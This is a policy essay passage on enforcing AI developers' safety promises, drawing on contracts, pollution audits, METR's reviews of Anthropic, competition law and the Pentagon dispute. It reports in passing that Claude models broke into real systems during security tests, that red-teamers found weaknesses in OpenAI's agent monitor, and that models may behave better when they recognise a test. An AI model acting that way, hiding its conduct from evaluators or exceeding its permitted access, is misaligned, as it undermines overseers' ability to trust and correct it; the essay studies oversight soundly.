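The payment is harder to get right. If a month's delay costs $530 million, as in the earlier example, skipping a 21-day inspection could be worth about $370 million to the developer. At $20 million a day, it would owe $420 million, more than it gained by cheating. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a fixed payment far larger than any loss the other party could reasonably expect, and a union doesn't lose $20 million when a model comes out a day early. The order to withdraw the model would probably be more useful. It would achieve very little if the developer had already published the weights, so the contract would need to forbid publishing them before inspection, even though a breach could not be undone.

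Few developers would sign without an exception for cases where a competitor ignores the rule. Under this draft, a developer must convince an arbitrator that the exception applies, whereas OpenAI left that decision to itself. But the arbitrator would need evidence about a competitor that had signed nothing, and competition law might become an obstacle if several rivals signed the same contract.

The developer would also want something in return. A union can offer not to strike, but a campaign group that offers to end its own campaign can't stop another group from starting one.

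### Who could sign for the people at risk

IndustriALL could sign on behalf of garment workers because its member unions included some of the people at risk from another building collapse. Those workers could report building hazards to their union and vote out leaders who failed them. A dangerous AI model might harm almost anyone, in any country, and the people at risk have no organisation in common.

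A union of the developer's staff would have the best information and could threaten a strike. But its members may own shares that would lose value if there were a delay, and they have no mandate from anyone outside the company. No such union is available yet, since Google has still not recognised the ones at DeepMind. Staff could more credibly sign an agreement on matters that concern them directly, such as their freedom to speak to the inspector.

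Campaign groups have plenty of willing signatories. For example, Team Human, a new movement that Hiscott and Hendrycks describe in *AISN #83* (2026), demands an international agreement to slow AI down. But anyone can start a movement, and a group that depends on a few donors might not survive long enough to bring a claim. A developer could also choose a friendly group. The *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter written with climate standards in mind, asks that companies have no part in selecting non-industry representatives, and that these representatives answer to the people they represent. A charity could easily meet the first request, but it is hard to see how it could answer to the public at large.

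An elected attorney general has a better claim to speak for the public, at least in their own state. California's and Delaware's attorneys general obtained safety terms from OpenAI when it restructured, and they can presumably go to court if OpenAI breaks those terms. The terms may be the most binding safety promise any frontier developer has made, and campaigners helped bring them about. But the attorneys general had that power only because OpenAI began as a charity, unlike most of its rivals.

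That leaves large customers, such as hospital groups or state governments, which could write the 21-day inspection into their next purchase contracts and could easily show a court what they had paid for. But they would be protecting their own interests, so the public would be protected only as long as it wanted the same thing. When the Pentagon bought models from OpenAI and Google, for example, it used its position as a customer to ask for fewer restrictions.

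## Checking whether an AI developer keeps its word

A hospital group that wrote the 21-day inspection into its contract would still need an inspector whose reports it could trust. Four economists and the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat ran an experiment on what makes inspectors report honestly.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has made many of its most polluting factories submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the factory chooses and pays. The auditor visits three times and measures the factory's water and air pollution. The rules are strict on paper. The regulator can revoke a dishonest firm's licence, and no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and factories both said a report could cost as little as $200. The average factory paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost around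 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were presumably making up their numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 plants in two industrial regions and moved a random half of them to a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
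- The auditor's fee, 45,000 rupees, came from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, and 29 percent falsely showed a plant complying. The new system cut these false passes by 80 percent. Reported pollution rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed at least half the gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat measurements. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones.

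Actual pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. But about three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt. Better auditors don't help when a company ignores its duty to file an audit.

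Because the researchers changed everything at once, they can't say how much each part contributed, but the combination probably matters. In the study of social audits described earlier, a change in who paid altered the number of recorded violations by less than a tenth. An auditor whom the client can drop next year has a reason to be lenient no matter who pays, and assigning auditors at random achieves little if nobody repeats their measurements.

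The audits in Gujarat were also easier to check than many AI audits. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get roughly the same number, so a repeat measurement can expose a false reading.

### What an outsider can check

| Duty | What checking it takes | The same check on a factory fire door |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report by a certain date | An internet connection | Seeing from the street that the factory has one |
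| Run a named test before release, or keep a safeguard switched on | Access to records, systems and staff | Going inside during a shift and opening it |
| Keep the risk from a model acceptably low | A measure that experts accept, which does not exist yet | Deciding whether it is good enough before anyone has written a fire code |

Campaigners can check online whether a developer has published a safety report, as they did when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, but they can't tell from a report whether the developer did what it describes.

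Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, they were off for 133 million contractor conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public knows because Anthropic disclosed it. A garment worker can see a chained door, but a contractor would be unlikely to notice a missing filter without asking about pathogens. Someone with access to the company's systems could have found that the filters were off in the first month.

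A developer can find problems just by preparing for an outside check. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. In August, staff assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR came across a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

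Access also lets evaluators test a safeguard by trying to defeat it. In a three-week exercise listed in METR's *Updates*, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety group, tried to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems. METR has not verified the fixes, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word, as a brand does when a factory says it has unlocked a door and nobody has checked.

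Reviewers cannot check whether a model is safe enough the way an inspector checks a building. The inspector can look up how wide an exit must be and how long a door must resist fire, because engineers learned these things from many fires. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to its contents page, the argument rests on eight claims, one of which is that harm from a severe, undetected form of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reviewer can judge how well that claim is argued but has no test for whether it is true.

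In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that talk of "verifying" safety is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. If a model does well on a test of its alignment, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or only better at the test. She would rather have evaluators produce and publish new evidence, as scientists do.

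The bodies that usually write technical standards may not be able to fill the gap soon. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and concluded that these bodies should stick to well-understood problems and leave the newest technical questions to faster-moving partners. Their case study was bias in language models. Researchers understand loss of control far less well, so standards for catastrophic risk are probably harder to write. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even measuring what models can do is becoming harder.

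Campaigners who want an enforceable promise should therefore ask mostly for duties that someone with access can check, such as the 21-day inspection. If they ask for a safe model, compliance will depend on an assessor's judgement, and repeating the measurement will not show whether that assessor was lenient.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, has probably looked more deeply inside a frontier developer than any other outside group that publishes its findings. Its reviews of Anthropic in autumn 2026 show how much an outside review depends on the terms of access.

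For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, but cut nothing. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough rather than because the safeguards were good. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a reader of the public version would conclude.

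In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the claim but found the company's evidence inadequate to support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In both cases, a reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed its more useful criticisms.

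The November assessment was much more extensive. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its evaluators held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. They did not ask for access to the unreleased models and did not have it. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

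METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. This disclosure is much better than silent deletion, but the public still has to take METR's word for the conclusion.

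Redactions do not always matter this much. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where marked in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

The access did expose a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but most readers would have taken it to mean a factor well below 2.

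The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a large enough acceleration as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in its stock market filing that it had met the threshold, though it cited what it expected from future models rather than anything it had observed in current ones.

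METR took no fee from Anthropic, only free use of its models, and had recently raised about $71 million in funding commitments. So unlike the Gujarat auditors, it doesn't rely on its client for money, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to carry out its checks. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A campaign could easily win a promise about that split, but METR had no contractual right to insist on checking it. METR also noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Job offers could affect assessors' independence too. One member of the team received an offer from Anthropic before or during the two organisations' work together, and declined it.

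After METR's first review of this type, in 2025, its staff acknowledged that their methods would fail if a developer tried to game them. The evaluators learned a good deal in the later reviews because Anthropic let them, so those reviews are weak evidence of what the same evaluators could learn from a company that wanted to hide something.

### Models that recognise a test

Factory managers often know when an inspector is coming. Those in Gujarat knew even under the new system, and could run their plants' pollution controls harder on the day of the visit. The usual remedy is an unannounced visit.

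Unannounced inspections work less well on AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has found that these models often suspect they are being tested. The clue can be in the task itself, such as an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave, so keeping the test date secret does not remove it. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will overstate how well it ordinarily behaves.

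Suppose a model breaks the rules in 2 percent of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90 percent of tests. An auditor who ran 1,000 tests would expect to see two violations instead of 20. Running 10,000 tests would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. (These figures are invented.)

In March, METR (2026) warned that an earlier model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment results for it, and Anthropic's August report lists the problem among its limitations. It would be sensible to let auditors draw a random sample of records from real work, so that they can compare the model's conduct there with its conduct in tests. This would be the closest equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements, but it would require access to customers' conversations or the company's own code, which developers have good reasons to guard.

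### The auditors due by the end of December

The companies that signed the September accord will choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. Nothing announced so far would assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund, or have someone else repeat a sample of their work.

It is also unclear what standard the auditors will use. On the timetable Stan sets out, companies hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for their safety controls. Those standards are internal, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules without assessing whether the rules are any good. Responsible Care's certificates had roughly the same weakness. The findings go to a board committee, so outsiders may learn little more than that an audit took place, unless the company chooses to publish more.

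Some companies will probably do better than the accord requires. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it for money. That rule is good but hard to apply to large firms. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, formed a partnership with it in December 2025 to sell AI services to big companies. Accenture may do the work honestly, but it would have more to lose than METR from a report that frightened Anthropic's customers.

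The planned Standards Authority could cheaply fix part of this problem by assigning each developer an auditor at random from the firms it certifies, so that no developer could choose a lenient one.

### Secrecy and who pays the inspectors

Developers have a serious case for withholding evidence. Details of how a model gets around safeguards could help criminals, and details of training are very valuable to competitors. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show other companies how to make faster progress. This argument matters to anyone who fears a race between developers, because publishing such details could make the race worse.

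Sharing secrets with auditors creates another place to steal them from. In 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. They later probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security (METR, 2026).

One option is to use inspectors with government security clearance, who could see everything and would face prosecution for leaking it. Chemical companies are already subject to a version of this under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A site facing a surprise inspection may cover equipment and log off its computers, but its government must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in some other way. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could refuse to show METR a training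 method but would have to offer other evidence on the same point. No country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work in a real dispute.

Cotra wants outside scientists to be able to judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Cleared inspectors would not meet that demand, because outsiders cannot tell a careful inspector from a careless one if all the evidence is secret. A second cleared team could repeat a sample of the first team's work, and a neutral person, instead of the developer, could decide which redactions were necessary. Developers could also release withheld evidence after a year or so, when much of it would be less useful to rivals.

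Paying for inspections is the easier problem. Suppose five developers each paid $10 million into a common fund, and a body that none of them controlled used it to hire and assign inspectors. Anthropic's share would be about 0.05% of its yearly spending on research computing, at its rate in the first half of 2026. Developers would need to commit their contributions several years ahead, because a developer that could stop paying after a bad report would regain most of its power over the inspectors.

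Secrecy also hinders checking much less when the duty is precise. If a developer must wait for a 21-day inspection to end before releasing a model, an inspector can announce that it released the model on day 14 without revealing anything about how the model works.

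## Companies outside the agreement, competition law and the state

An inspector can catch a developer that breaks its contract, but has no power over one that never signed. If the contract delays a product, some customers will go to a developer outside the contract that sells a similar product sooner. This is an example of leakage, the movement of restricted activity to companies or places that the rule does not cover.

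### One developer out of four

Suppose four developers each have a quarter of the sales in a risky business, such as AI agents that can break into computer systems. One of them agrees to withdraw its agents. If four-fifths of its customers switch to the other three developers and the rest do without, the developer gives up 25% of the market's original sales, but the risky business to which the public is exposed shrinks by only 5%.

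The table varies how many developers join. In the third column, each developer that stays out can grow by at most 40 percent, perhaps because it can't get more chips. The last column covers a different danger, which begins as soon as anybody builds a certain model. Without the agreement, all four developers would build it on the same day. Those that join wait six months.

| Developers that join | Risky business left, if rivals can grow freely | Risky business left, if rivals can grow by 40% | Delay before the first dangerous model |
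|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 1 | 95 | 95 | None |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | None |
| 3 | 85 | 35 | None |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 months |

An agreement among three developers is well worth having if the danger grows with the amount of business and the fourth developer is short of chips. But if the danger comes from the first model, the agreement only puts the fourth developer in the lead.

Real developers are not level with each other, which can help. Suppose they would build the dangerous model in months 12, 14, 16 and 24. If only the leader waits six months, the runner-up gets there in month 14, so the public gains two months and the leader loses its place. If the top three all wait, nobody builds the model before month 18. The public gains the full six months even though the fourth developer never signed, because it was too far behind to take advantage. (It might catch up faster with the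 money from its new customers.)

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In April 2006 Greenpeace published *Eating Up the Amazon*, which traced soybeans from newly cleared rainforest through the American trader Cargill to the chicken that McDonald's sold in Europe. Activists in chicken costumes turned up at McDonald's restaurants in Britain. McDonald's soon sided with Greenpeace and, with other European food companies, pressured the traders. On 24 July two Brazilian trade associations, whose members handled about 90 percent of the country's soy, promised not to buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after that date.

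The farmers had promised nothing, but they had hardly anyone else to sell to. Traders and environmental groups ran the scheme together. They used satellite images to find soy on newly cleared land, and the traders refused to buy from those farms. The traders' promise was supposed to last two years, but they kept renewing it and made it indefinite in 2016. They also moved the cut-off date for land clearing to July 2008 to match a new Brazilian forest law.

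*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs and colleagues, 2015) found that in the two years before the agreement, nearly 30 percent of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1 percent. In the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna that the moratorium did not cover, between 11 and 23 percent of each year's new soy fields still replaced natural vegetation.

Those shares don't show how much forest the moratorium saved. Brazil's government was cracking down on illegal clearing in the same years, and a farmer could plant soy on old pasture and clear new forest for the cattle. *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr and colleagues, 2020) tries to isolate the moratorium's effect by comparing land that suits soy with land that doesn't, in the Amazon and in the Cerrado, before and after 2006. It estimates that the moratorium prevented 18,000 square kilometres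 of deforestation in ten years, give or take 9,000. If the moratorium pushed some soy farmers into the Cerrado, the comparison would overstate its effect. The study also concludes that the traders depended on the government's land registers and satellite monitoring.

The soy moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets most landowners in the Amazon clear up to a fifth of their property. A farmer who legally cleared a field after the cut-off date couldn't sell soy from it to the big traders. Farmers' groups complained that a cartel of foreign companies had overruled the Brazilian parliament.

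Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, passed a law in 2024 to withdraw tax breaks from companies in agreements stricter than Brazilian environmental law. In August 2025, staff at CADE, the national competition authority, opened a case against the two associations and about 30 traders and ordered them to suspend the moratorium. The staff objected that competitors were jointly deciding whom to buy from and sharing sensitive commercial information. A judge blocked the order within days, and CADE's tribunal later postponed it until January 2026.

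The tax law took effect that same month after a long fight in the Supreme Court, and within days the association representing Cargill, Bunge and ADM announced it was leaving the moratorium. According to a state auditor's preliminary estimate, soy traders received roughly 4.7 billion reais (about $840 million) of these tax breaks between 2019 and 2024. Mato Grosso's law made it more expensive for traders to refuse soy excluded by the moratorium than to buy it, reversing the incentive that McDonald's and Greenpeace had created twenty years earlier, in 2006.

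### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks went through something similar much faster. In April 2021, 43 of them founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under the United Nations' environment programme. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030. More than 140 banks eventually joined.

In October 2022, 19 US state attorneys general, nearly all Republicans, demanded documents from six large American banks about their membership of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Texas threatened to exclude members from its bond business, and Republicans in Congress investigated what they called a "climate cartel". All six banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office. Canadian and Japanese banks followed. The remaining members loosened the alliance's rules in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left,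 and the alliance closed that October.

No court had ruled that the alliance broke competition law. The investigations and the threat of lost business were enough to make banks leave, partly because they gave up very little by doing so. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez found that banks that joined neither lent less to polluting industries nor charged them more than other banks did, so the promise had been easy to make.

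The soy traders' promise worked, which makes their case more worrying for AI campaigners. Nearly all the buyers joined the moratorium, which kept leakage down but also let farmers call it a cartel.

### Who has stayed out

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only founders of the planned Standards Authority, although other companies may join once it exists. Meta is the most important company not involved. In August 2026 Trump phoned Mark Zuckerberg about an earlier version of the plan, in which the government would have had a role. Zuckerberg argued that the plan's leaders should share Trump's light-touch approach but did not ask him to drop it, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Zuckerberg declined in September to join the slowdown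 Dario Amodei had proposed, citing liability and competition.

Yet Zuckerberg helped shape the accord that Meta signed with Trump later that month. The idea came out of a conversation he took part in, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He seems to object less to a promise to the president than to a standards body that his rivals designed.

Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is about "who writes them", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

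Chinese developers are outside all of these arrangements, and American campaigners have very little influence over them. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Moonshot's Kimi K3, the open model released in July, as having reached frontier-level performance. If such a developer were three months behind the leaders, a six-month pause by every American company would delay a dangerous model by only three months, and the model would then be released openly, so nobody could withdraw it.

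American policy has not closed this gap. In August the White House agreed with the main developers on a voluntary review of new models, which can last up to 30 days before release. Open models appear to be exempt, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The Chinese models that worry officials most are therefore outside the review. (The administration has not published the rules, so even some developers aren't sure what they cover.)

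### What competition law allows

The leading developers could address leakage by all agreeing to slow down together, but American law treats this kind of agreement most harshly. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output without considering whether the agreements had any benefits. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

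Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies this to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett (2023), in which developers pause when anyone's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The scheme has four versions.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
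| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when one of them fails | Considerable; a court may condemn it automatically |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure anywhere | Still real, but easier to defend if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective |
| Legal requirement | The government orders the pause | None |

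Pressure campaigns can call for a voluntary pause without legal risk under competition law, but this version of a pause is also the most exposed to leakage, where customers move to rival developers. A promise that depends less on what rivals do carries less legal risk, but the developer may lose more customers by making it.

A developer could argue that a joint pause prevents a disaster, but the US Supreme Court has rejected a similar argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to compete on price, saying that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The court held that nobody may defend a restraint on the ground that competition itself is dangerous. An AI company's lawyers would have to show why that decision does not apply to a pause.

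On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his call for a slowdown and the heads of the other three publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs would not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to the companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

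The plaintiffs will probably struggle to show that a few public messages amounted to an agreement, let alone that it made anyone's chatbot worse, since the companies kept building more powerful models. But the suit gives other companies a reason to stay out of joint efforts. Constantin points out that Meta and Microsoft, which did not publicly accept Amodei's proposal, are not defendants.

Damages could be substantial if such a case succeeded, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. As an invented example, suppose a court decided that a pause had cost each of 10 million American subscribers a dollar a month for six months. The loss would be $60 million, and the companies would owe $180 million. They could afford to pay, but few general counsels would recommend signing the agreement.

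### An exemption for safety

Most of the cooperation that safety researchers want is probably legal already. Felstead thinks courts would usually accept joint testing and the exchange of incident reports. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Legal uncertainty is still an obstacle, and it grew in December 2024, when the two federal competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on how rivals may work together.

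Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act requires courts to weigh the merits of joint research instead of condemning it automatically, and it limits damages to the actual loss for companies that notify the government. It doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint pause. Felstead proposes adding an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review.

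The Law Reform Institute has drafted a narrower bill, modelled on an exemption for companies that warn each other about cyberattacks. It would protect developers that exchange information or assistance about the risks of frontier models. Under it, OpenAI could safely warn Google about a dangerous capability, but the two companies would still take a legal risk if they agreed to stop work on it.

A company can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan. The Workers Rights Consortium, which student activists had launched against Nike and its competitors, did this for a programme under which universities would require clothing brands to buy from factories that paid a living wage. In 2011 the department said it had no plans to challenge the programme, partly because university clothing was a small part of the clothing market, so the effect on competition would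 be slight. The leading AI developers could not make that argument, because a pause that covered only a small part of their market would be nearly useless.

A favourable letter also doesn't stop private plaintiffs, who brought the September case without government help. Amodei had anticipated the difficulty in the essay that started the dispute, where he wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between developers "or at least" enabled them.

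### Would safety rules shut out rivals?

Gomez's charge of a cartel deserves an answer even from people who want the rules. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that leading companies already have the lawyers, security staff and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. A $30 million audit would cost OpenAI 0.06 percent of its annualised revenue, but it would cost a start-up that earns $100 million a year 30 percent.

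Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all say they want rules for a small class of very powerful models. If the Standards Authority covered only those models, a start-up with a modest model would pay nothing. Cohere would have a stronger case if the threshold gradually fell, or if large customers began to demand the certificate from every developer.

Open models are a harder problem, because a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would effectively ban open weights at the frontier and so remove the cheapest competition that OpenAI and Anthropic face. The rule might still be a good one. The founders' financial interest in it doesn't make it wrong, just as Meta's and Nvidia's interest in open models doesn't make their objections wrong. But that interest is a good reason to let somebody other than the founders set the threshold. Campaigners could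 ask for seats on the authority's board for smaller developers and people outside the industry, and for the authority to publish its reasons whenever it refuses a certificate.

### The government against Anthropic

The kind of pause Felstead considers safest requires a government that wants a pause. But in February 2026, the American government punished a developer for insisting on its own restrictions.

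The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to call the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to make Anthropic remove the two restrictions. Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day the Pentagon announced the label and told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, according to Olivier Alais, a human rights fellow at Harvard. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models.

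Anthropic sued in two courts and got different provisional rulings. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order and one version of the label, because she thought the government was probably retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version, which rested on another statute. While it fought the case, Anthropic could therefore keep selling to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon.

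The lost contract was worth at most $200 million, less than half a percent of what Anthropic now earns in a year. The instruction to contractors was much more dangerous to the company, since large customers such as Amazon also work for the military. But the formal notice was narrower than the announcement and, by Anthropic's account, affected only work on Pentagon contracts. Anthropic also gained customers from the publicity, as the ChatGPT boycott showed. In September the company signed an accord with the same president.

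This was a fairly good outcome for a company that defied the Pentagon, but Anthropic was growing very fast and had plenty of other customers. A weaker developer might have given in to the threat alone.

The Pentagon got its AI from OpenAI and Google. This is an almost pure case of leakage, although OpenAI later set limits on surveillance that preserved part of what Anthropic had asked for. Alais calls a system that depends on one company's willingness to lose money "a single point of failure".

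A campaign that asks a developer to refuse military work therefore has to account for both the sale the company would lose and how the government might respond. Few campaigns against clothing brands had to consider the government's response, because the US government had no interest in which factory made Nike's shoes.

### Do private rules delay the law?

Governments can also use a voluntary promise as a reason to do nothing. In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured how much regulation each group wanted. Even modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for stricter laws. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

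This is awkward for campaigners, because they need the whole industry to take part to prevent leakage. A weak promise from every developer may be worse than a weak promise from two if it persuades legislators that the problem is solved.

We can't predict from experiments about pollution how Congress will treat AI, and the American record so far is ambiguous. Duball reports that the United States stuck to self-regulation after September's accord. But the accord probably didn't cause that, because the administration was considering two regulators at the start of September, and the industry would have run both (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*).

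Private rules have sometimes led to laws. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, wrote a code for American companies in South Africa under apartheid. It asked them to desegregate their workplaces and give equal pay for equal work. In 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to impose sanctions on South Africa. The same act required American employers with more than 25 workers there to follow a code much like Sullivan's, which had given legislators a tested text to copy. But critics had said for years that Sullivan's code gave companies a respectable excuse to stay in the country, and in 1987 Sullivan himself gave up on it and told the companies to leave.

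AI safety policies are a smaller example. Alais notes that Anthropic's staff designed the company's policy partly to test practices they hoped regulators would later require. Other developers published similar policies before California made them compulsory. Companies that already had a policy had less reason to oppose the law, and Anthropic supported it. Companies still write their own policies under the law, which was the main weakness of the voluntary ones.

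A private rule seems more likely to help legislation when companies that follow it are losing business to companies that don't, because they then want a law that binds their rivals too. But a company in that position may prefer to drop the rule, as the soy traders did, so campaigners could write support for legislation into the agreement. A developer that accepts the 21-day inspection could also promise to support a law that imposes the same inspection on all developers, and not to pay for lobbying or political advertising against it. Outsiders could check much of this from public records of lobbying and donations.
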